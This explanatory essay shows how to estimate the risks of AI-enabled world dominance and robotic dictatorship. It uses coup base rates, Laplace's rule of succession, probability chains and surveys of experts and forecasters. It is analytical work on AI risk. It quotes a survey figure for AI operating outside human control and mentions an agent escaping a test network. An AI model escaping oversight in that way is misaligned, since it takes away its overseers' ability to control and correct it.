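To estimate how likely a risk is, we can start with its base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened in the past. If a country has had three coup attempts in sixty years, 5 per cent is a reasonable first guess for the chance of one next year, and anyone who proposes a higher figure has to explain what has changed.

### What the record of coups can tell us

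Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. They define an attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. In 227 cases, or 49.7 per cent, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. Africa had 169 attempts and the Americas 145. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded.

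By 2023 the count had risen to 491 attempts in about 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is about four per 100 country-years, but the rate depends heavily on who governs.

| Type of state | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 5.6% | 22% | 16 |
| Rule by one strongman | 13% | 23% | 7 |
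| Rule by a dominant party | 22.6% | 16.7% | 3 |
| All states | 100% | 100% | 4 |

About half the coup attempts succeed whatever the type of state, but that rate doesn't apply to every plot, because plotters who fail may go to prison or die, and most wait until they think their chances are good. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to open action, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, includes thwarted conspiracies. Counting a hypothetical 200 genuine conspiracies thwarted between 1950 and 2010 would lower the success rate from 50 to 35 per cent.

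Most of these coups happened in countries that are unlikely to be the first to replace their soldiers with robots. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counted 29 coups after 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the UN's Human Development Index. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found that a country with the income and political history of the United States was extremely unlikely to return to authoritarian rule. He warns that such forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist. An army of robots would change one of those mechanisms, so his result is a better guide to the next few years than to 2050.

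Coup data also leave out power grabs by a head of state who already commands the army, although Forethought's route through open loyalty to the leader starts with such a person. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution denies them. One example is President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024, which the German research institute GIGA (2025) describes as a self-coup in a well-institutionalised democracy.

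Estimates that leave out incumbents miss a large share of democratic breakdowns. Treisman sorted past breakdowns by cause and found that incumbents were responsible for 39, 49 or 76 per cent of them, depending on the measure of democracy. The highest figure covers only the years since 1972, when coups were becoming rarer. Incumbents don't usually rely on martial law. According to Asia Times, only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involve an emergency declaration, and attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections are much more common.

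Base rates also change. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* reports 142 coup attempts in Latin America since 1950, only five of them since 2000. An analyst in 2000 who projected the rate of the previous fifty years forward would have expected about 52 attempts by the end of 2018.

The data also change. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions, so an assessor should note which version of the data a figure comes from.

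### Events that have never happened

The base rate for robotic authoritarian control is zero so far, but zero is a bad estimate, because everything that has ever happened once had a base rate of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century, now known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is:

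P(next trial) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule comes from treating every possible rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely at the start and then updating on the record. In effect, it adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. For an event that has never happened, s is 0. The probability of at least one occurrence in the next m trials is then:

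P(at least one in m trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

Benin's history of coup attempts illustrates the rule. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, the country had nine attempts in its first 15 years of independence and no more for the 50 years after January 1975. The rule would then have put the probability of an attempt in 2025 at 1/52, or about 2 per cent. That December, soldiers seized the national television station in a coup attempt that neighbouring states helped to defeat.

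The 2 per cent estimate may still have been sound. If 52 countries had equally long quiet records, the rule would predict about one attempt a year among them. But someone who used Benin's whole record since 1960, and counted the nine attempts as falling in nine separate years out of 65, would have estimated 10/67, or 15 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in which years they treat as comparable to 2025.

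The choice of comparison class matters far more for robotic authoritarian control. An example is the claim that a ruler will use machines to stay in power for a year after most of his soldiers and police refuse his orders.

| Comparison class | Years without the event | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the first states, roughly | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Years from 1950 to 2026 | 77 | 1.3% | 11% |
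| Years in which armies have used armed drones | 25 | 3.7% | 28% |
| Years in which robots could do a police officer's whole job | 0 | 50% | 91% |

The top row is too low as a guide to the future, because for almost all of those 5,000 years there were no machines that could have obeyed the ruler. The bottom row is absurd because, with no data, the rule returns its starting assumption of an even chance in every trial. The two middle rows seem more sensible but are surely too high for next year, because the formula doesn't account for the fact that the necessary robots don't exist yet.

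Switching from years to country-years changes the estimate only slightly. Since 1950 there have been about 12,600 country-years without the event, and the next ten years will add about 1,950. The formula gives 13 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the table, because the estimate depends mainly on the length of the future period relative to the past one. Changing the starting assumption has a larger effect. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that leads to (s + ½) / (n + 1), which roughly halves the estimates for the next year in the top three rows.

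An assessor who uses the rule should choose the comparison class before calculating and show the result for at least one other class. If the results differ as much as they do here, the rule has not provided an estimate. The assessor would then do better to estimate when suitable robots will exist and, separately, how likely robotic control would be once they did.

### Failed bids for world rule

The obvious comparison for first-mover dominance is with earlier empires. 80,000 Hours lists the Mongols, who controlled about 20 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people, and the British Empire, which controlled about a quarter of each. In the mid-1980s, about a third of humanity lived under communist governments. Hitler also wanted to dominate the world but fell far short.

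If these are four failed bids, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 6 chance, or 17 per cent. But nobody in London planned to rule the whole world, and removing the British Empire for that reason raises the chance to 1 in 5. Adding Alexander, Rome, Napoleon and other conquerors to make a list of 20 would lower it to 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. The figure for the communist states is also misleading, because they never formed a single power. Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969.

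All these figures are for one bid, so a forecast also needs the number of bids. 80,000 Hours notes that there have been almost no explicit attempts to conquer very large territories for nearly fifty years. But it warns against relying on this trend, because fifty years is a short time in history and Russia has invaded Ukraine.

The value of this record as evidence depends on why these regimes failed. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib in 2005 whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived for inherent or accidental reasons. Their failure is good evidence about the next attempt if a flaw in totalitarian rule brought them down, but if they were unlucky or made avoidable mistakes, a later dictator could learn from them. Four cases, or even twenty, are too few to show which explanation is right.

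### Multiplying the steps

A chain splits a scenario into steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, as in the example of the burst pipe:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

80,000 Hours uses a chain of three steps to estimate the risk of stable totalitarianism, a regime that lasts for many thousands of years or for ever. The estimate covers roughly the next century.

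| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible to entrench a regime in this way | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to do it | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |

The product is 0.3125 per cent, or 1 in 320, which 80,000 Hours gives as 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. It says it is unsure about all three numbers. Doubling all three would raise the product to 2.5 per cent and halving them would lower it to about 0.04 per cent, so fairly modest doubts about each step allow answers that differ by a factor of 64.

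The 25 per cent for an attempt looks low. About half the world's countries, roughly 90, are autocracies. If the technology existed and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of trying during the century, the chance that at least one tried would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. But most of those countries are weak, and a weak country would be less likely to succeed. An assessor who raises the 25 per cent to include them should therefore also reconsider the 5 per cent for success, which 80,000 Hours set low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

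### Caplan's 5 per cent

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) estimates the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours quotes a passage in which Caplan explains how his estimate would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
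| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Estimates like these have to be consistent. If Caplan puts the risk at 25 per cent under a single world state and 5 per cent overall, he can't think a single world state is more than 20 per cent likely, because 0.2 × 0.25 is already 0.05. A reader who thinks it much less likely should lower the total or explain which other futures account for the rest. The number of countries matters so much to Caplan because he sees world government as the main political danger. On Econlib he suggested that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could be used to justify a world government.

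Caplan's 5 per cent is 16 times the result from 80,000 Hours, but the two figures cannot be compared directly because Caplan allows ten times as long for the regime to appear. Spread evenly, his estimate would be about 0.5 per cent per century, which looks close to the 0.3 per cent from 80,000 Hours. But an even spread makes little sense if the danger depends on a technology that might arrive in the next few decades.

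The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Caplan's is for a regime that governs the world for at least a thousand years. The 80,000 Hours calculation is for one that entrenches itself indefinitely, even if it dominates only a substantial part of the world. If the figures matched when converted to the same period, the match would be a coincidence and would not confirm either.

### Why long chains give low answers

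If each of five steps has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. At 0.7 per step it is 17 per cent, and at 0.9 it is 59 per cent. Few people would insist on 0.7 rather than 0.5 for a single step in a speculative scenario, yet over five steps that choice changes the result more than fivefold. People also tend to avoid figures like 95 per cent because they sound overconfident, and in a chain this apparent caution pushes the result towards zero.

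In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One win cannot prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But the stages were clearly connected, because a candidate who does well in the early votes has shown he has the support he will need later.

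Such connections can matter more than the individual numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will transform warfare. If it does, each of five steps towards dominance has a 90 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Seen separately, every step has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying them gives 3 per cent. The correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = about 30 per cent

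The true conditional probabilities in this example are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent. They rise because each completed step is evidence that AI has transformed warfare. An assessor who assigns 50 per cent to each of the five steps has forgotten to assume that the earlier steps happened.

Success at one step can also make the next more likely. Caplan pointed out that a totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to let future leaders learn from abroad, or it will fall behind. What they learn may weaken their loyalty to the system. A state that had already conquered its neighbours would not have this problem, so dominance would make succession easier.

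Some connections between steps lower the overall probability. A leader that gets close to dominance frightens its rivals, who become more likely to sabotage its data centres or attack it, so success in the early steps makes the later ones harder. Assessors can account for this by imagining, at each step, that the earlier ones have happened and asking what everyone would do next.

An assessor can also check a chain by splitting one of its steps. If building the weapons in quantity has a 50 per cent chance, and the assessor splits that step into getting the factories and getting the chips, the two probabilities should still multiply to 50 per cent, or about 70 per cent each if they are equal. If the assessor gives each part 50 per cent instead, the chain's overall probability halves only because the step was split.

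### When there are several routes

A chain describes one route, but an outcome may have several. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is:

P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

80,000 Hours describes four routes to stable totalitarianism:

- A totalitarian government gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.
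- International institutions become powerful and drift towards totalitarianism.
- Someone uses AI to undermine democratic institutions from within and seize power.
- A totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country without conquering anyone.

With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per cent, the formula gives just under 2 per cent, almost the same as their sum. Addition fails when the probabilities are large. Four routes at 30 per cent each would add up to 120 per cent, while the formula gives 76 per cent.

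The three-step calculation doesn't seem to cover the last route, because its final step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. But 80,000 Hours thinks that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, so its 0.3 per cent estimate probably leaves out an important part of the risk it describes. A regime in one country is less severe than a worldwide one, so an assessor should estimate it separately rather than add it to the total for world rule.

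The formula can also give too high an answer, because routes often depend on the same condition. Suppose all four need a technology that has a 25 per cent chance of existing, and each would have a 50 per cent chance once it did. Each route then has a probability of 12.5 per cent, and the formula gives 41 per cent for at least one. That is impossible, since none of them can happen without the technology. The assessor should apply the formula only to what happens once the technology exists:

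0.25 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = about 23 per cent

Even if nobody knows how the routes are connected, the total probability is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities.

### When a step is missing

Short chains often overstate the risk because they treat the steps they leave out as certain. For example, an estimate might combine a 50 per cent chance of capable police robots by 2045 with a 50 per cent chance that some dictator then buys enough of them, giving a 25 per cent risk of robotic control by that date. But the robots would also have to obey him alone, keep working without technicians who might refuse, resist hackers and hold the country for a year after the human police had turned against him. If each of those four steps had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the risk would be 6 per cent.

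A missing step is hard to notice because the remaining steps still make a good story, and the conjunction fallacy shows that a story can be convincing without being probable. One way to find a missing step is to imagine that 2045 has passed without a robotic dictatorship and write down why. The reasons might include a supplier that stopped sending software updates, a strike at the power stations or generals who blocked the purchase. The assessor should then check whether the chain already allows for each reason. If the assessor gave the purchase only 50 per cent partly because the generals might resist, adding a separate step for their resistance would count it twice.

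## What forecasters and experts estimate, and how far to trust them

An assessor who has multiplied the probabilities in a chain of steps can compare the result with other people's estimates. Most published estimates are for related outcomes, such as an AI disaster that kills a certain number of people, rather than for first-mover dominance or robotic authoritarian control. The assessor therefore first needs to work out how much of an estimate concerns either risk.

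### Deaths and damage

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. In the ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

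Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI. Weapons make up more of this list than the rank of military systems suggests, because an AI agent that attacks a network is also a weapon. The 62 per cent figure is weak evidence about the risk of world war, because a single airliner crash can kill far more than 50 people.

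*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a higher threshold for deaths. Between September and November 2025, the University of Queensland and MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

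For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". One of the risks, weapons and cyberattacks, included malware and AI-designed biological weapons as well as drones. On average, the experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and a 12 per cent chance if they took "pragmatic" measures.

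The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Smaller losses can also add up over five years. LEAP's median expert expects annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that pace the total would pass $100 billion in 2029, although AI would cause only part of it.

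In October 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the probability that various calamities would kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. They did this to inform the work of Sentinel, an organisation that looks for emerging catastrophes. Samotsvety (2024) put AI at 10 per cent, a third world war at 12 per cent and war of any kind at 23 per cent. The same event could count under several headings, so the figures can't be added together.

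Six forecasters gave estimates for AI, and they ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. One of them saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70 per cent chance of a million deaths if it came and 20 per cent if it did not:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This forecaster counted wars fought with AI. Another was unsure whether to count wars caused by AI, so part of the spread in estimates may come from different readings of the question. A reply under the forum version of the forecasts, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, describes the exercise as "pretty casual".

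Prominent individuals have given similar or higher figures for human extinction from AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Since extinction would kill more than a million people, Hubinger's estimate for a million deaths must be at least as high. That makes him more pessimistic than Samotsvety's pooled forecast, but we can't tell from one person's estimate how much equally well-informed people disagree.

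### Power and control

The LEAP question closest to robotic authoritarian control was how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, will class as authoritarian in 2040. It now classes two that way, China and Russia. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect about two in 2040. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance of at least four and a 5 per cent chance of at least five. Reaching four would mean two of today's eight large democracies turning authoritarian.

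The 25 per cent applies only if progress is rapid, and slower progress carries some risk too. The question doesn't require robots, because a government can censor newspapers and rig elections while its police remain human. The count would not change if China or Russia automated its police.

The Delphi study's estimate of 18 per cent for "power centralization", or 11 per cent with pragmatic measures, is an even less direct measure of the risk of robotic control. Its definition covers any concentration of power and resources among those with powerful AI that leads to unfair distribution and more inequality, so a dictator or a company that captured a large market could qualify. The researchers admit that their scale may not treat different harms equally, since authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

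First-mover dominance would require very few actors to control advanced AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from its own members and those of partner institutes. Respondents used a slider to indicate whether two or three actors, or dozens, would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six per cent leaned towards two or three, and 54 per cent towards dozens.

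These figures are shares of respondents, so they don't mean that concentration has a 46 per cent chance. Answers also differed by age, with 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older, who were the largest group. Even the survey's most concentrated outcome falls short of dominance, because two or three actors could hold one another in check. Respondents also thought that military AI made war between great powers more likely, which supports estimating the risk of war separately from the risk of dominance.

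The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026. Most of them work or used to work for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

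"Outside human control" could mean one agent escaping from a test network or machines governing a country. The respondents seem to have had many mild cases in mind, because only one in four gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. The 33 per cent figure also concerns a different danger from robotic dictatorship, because a robotic dictatorship needs machines that obey. The survey is more directly relevant to war, since respondents ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the greatest military risk.

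### Why the figures differ

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts | AI weapons and cyberattacks cause catastrophic harm | September 2030 | 21%, or 12% with measures |
| Samotsvety | AI kills more than a million people in one year | October 2034 | 10% |
| National security practitioners | AI operates outside human control | About 2036 | 33% |

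LEAP's low threshold and late deadline explain much of its high figure. If the event happens, the median expert gives it a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance by 2031. Multiplying these by LEAP's overall median gives roughly 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031.

The 16 per cent is lower than the Delphi study's 21 per cent, even though LEAP's question covers every kind of AI accident and attack, has a far lower threshold for deaths and allows slightly more time. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi study counted harms to democracy and rights, which LEAP left out, or because some Delphi experts added up many small losses. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and how the researchers combined the answers.

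The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they know best. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's employees sat on the panel. Two of 272 people can't have changed the averages much, so self-selection is the more serious problem.

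The Delphi figures also assume what governments will do, whereas most forecasters have to guess. Someone who thinks pragmatic measures have an even chance should combine the two figures for weapons:

0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 12 = 16.5 per cent

Even that is rough, because the researchers did not specify the measures and each expert may have imagined different ones.

The study's most quoted finding, "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026), applies individually to 18 of the 24 risks studied. If those 18 risks were independent and had exactly a 10 per cent probability each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The researchers did not estimate this combined chance, and they caution that the outcomes are probably connected. For example, a single AI arms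 race could cause several of them.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose three forecasters give 1, 10 and 40 per cent. Their mean is 17 per cent and their median is 10. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds, which starts by turning each probability p into odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3. Multiplying them gives about 0.00075, and the cube root of that is about 0.091. To turn the pooled odds back into a probability:

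p = odds / (1 + odds) = 0.091 / 1.091 = about 8 per cent

Each method reacts differently when one forecaster takes a more extreme position.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| 1%, 10%, 80% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 2% |

One alarmed forecaster can raise the mean a lot, and one very confident sceptic can pull the geometric mean almost to zero. Neither has much effect on the median, which is a drawback if one of them knows something the others don't.

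The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has a different theory of how the world works, and nobody can tell which one of the theories is right, the mean of their probabilities is the correct probability. If they all have the same theory but make errors in weighing the evidence, there is a better case for the median or the geometric mean of odds.

Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. The group combined them using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 9.7 per cent, and rounded the result to 10. The median is 13 per cent and the mean is 17. The Delphi study used means. If Samotsvety had done the same, its figure would have been much closer to the 21 per cent for weapons.

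Pooling forecasts can also produce a number that neither side of a disagreement believes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The mean of the two is about 10 per cent, and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 per cent.

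LEAP has a milder form of the same problem. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An assessor who reports the median should also report the range of answers, because the median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

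The Delphi study gives a 95 per cent interval of 15.1 to 27.5 for its weapons figure. This interval measures uncertainty about the average expert's opinion. Questioning ten times as many experts would narrow it without making their predictions more accurate.

### The error over LEAP's scenarios

To use LEAP's 25 per cent for failing democracies, an assessor needs a probability that AI progress will be rapid. The institute presented LEAP's early results as probabilities of several scenarios for the speed of AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched events.

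A share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 40 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60 per cent will choose "slow". Another thinks the panel will be unanimous, with a 40 per cent chance that it chooses "rapid". Both would answer 40 per cent, although the first is certain that most of the panel will not choose "rapid".

Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal published a full explanation. The institute corrected both the report and the post. The error doesn't affect forecasts in which panellists assumed rapid progress and estimated what would follow. But an assessor who wants to multiply the 25 per cent by the probability of rapid progress has to find that probability elsewhere.

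A later LEAP question avoided the confusion by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80 per cent. This is still a forecast of what the panel will think. If the panel's standards rose as AI improved, most members might not agree that AGI exists even if the technology met the definition.

### The forecasters' record

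From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. They worked through four stages designed to encourage accurate forecasts, according to Hadshar and the institute. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers.

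The forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying than one, but they may have a common cause, since someone who underestimated how fast AI was improving in general would get many questions wrong.

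The same thing nearly happened again in 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In April the record at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median LEAP expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

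The panel has revised its estimates in response to such results. Between its first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs more. That is a good sign, since it means they don't simply defend their old numbers. But if their estimates keep rising, the current ones may still be too low.

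An assessor should therefore expect capable weapons somewhat earlier than the median forecast, but should not raise every estimate of catastrophe by the same proportion. Whether a ruler can hold a country with robots also depends on generals, technicians and foreign governments, and forecasters' record on software tests is not evidence of how well they understand those. Some estimates of catastrophe may even be too high, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, though neither group's forecasts of those outcomes can be checked yet.

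Long-range political forecasts provide a little evidence on how far to trust experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. By analogy, specialists may be more useful for predicting which states will acquire robot armies than which will conquer their neighbours. But both kinds of event in the study had happened many times before, unlike world dominance or a robotic dictatorship.

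For events that rare, even a long wait may not reveal whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance in the next ten years, another gives it 1 per cent, and an assessor starts by trusting them equally. If ten years pass without the catastrophe, the pessimist's share of that trust should fall to:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = about 48 per cent

The ten quiet years would barely change the assessor's mind, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as the year a police force first buys a thousand armed robots, are more useful for this purpose because they can turn out wrong while there is still time to learn from them.

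## Estimates for the short, medium and long term

Estimates for the years to 2030 can draw on the weapons that armies have already bought or ordered. Those for 2050 depend on trends in AI and conflicting forecasts of where they lead, and those for 2100 rest mostly on argument. Estimates for later dates therefore need wider ranges, even if the method of calculation is the same.

### What counts as evidence for each period

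Armies usually wait years between ordering a new weapon and having it in large numbers. If a government is going to police a large country with robots by 2030, it is probably already placing orders and building factories. No government is publicly known to have ordered armed robots on that scale. The absence of orders is less reassuring about drones, which factories can produce within months, and least reassuring about cyber agents, which a state can copy as fast as it can find computers to run them.

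Forecasts about civilian robots help a little. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance to a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. But arresting someone who fights back is much harder than learning to fold laundry from a video. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes a professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, who regards humanoid robots as still experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and see and handle things poorly.

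For 2050, the speed of AI progress matters most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the LEAP panel gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The overall chances are therefore roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The panel's definition of AGI covers only work that is mainly non-physical, so these figures can help estimate when software might plan a police operation, but not when a robot could carry it out.

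*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. Researchers may have responded to real progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date fits that habit, but the 2061 date was more than 40 years away, which suggests that at least part of the change was a response to evidence.

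The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoid robots will change the world soon. He points out that earlier technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. A ruler doesn't have to reshape the economy to get a robot police force, but Brooks's objection applies in full if the ruler also wants robots to repair the police robots and run the power stations.

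There is even less evidence about 2100. If AI leads to a century of technical progress in a decade, today's trends are a poor guide to the weapons of 2060. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could be this fast even if AI does not improve itself, and Pruet and colleagues warn that no institution is ready for military science to advance at that speed. An assessor can still check whether an argument about 2100 is consistent and its assumptions are plausible.

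### From a yearly rate to a probability

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. The probability that the event happens at some point in those t years is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^t

At 1 per cent a year, the event has a 9.6 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 63 per cent chance within a hundred. Simple multiplication would give 10 per cent and 100 per cent, so it works well for small risks over short periods and badly otherwise. To find the yearly rate from a probability, turn the formula round:

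h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t)

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) treats many risks as yearly risks, including extinction from an asteroid. A constant yearly rate makes sense for asteroids, because the solar system will be much the same in 2090 as it is now. It makes less sense for a risk that depends on inventions and laws.

An assessor who doesn't know the yearly rate should convert each possible rate into a probability for the whole period, and then average those probabilities. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. Over the 74 years to 2100, those rates give probabilities of 0.7 and 52 per cent, which average 27 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives 31 per cent, which is too high because it ignores that, at the higher rate, the event is more likely to have happened already, so later years add less to the total.

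### Why Caplan's risk is unlikely to be even

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world totalitarian government. Spread evenly over a thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, or about 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) a year. The risk by 2100 would then be about 0.4 per cent.

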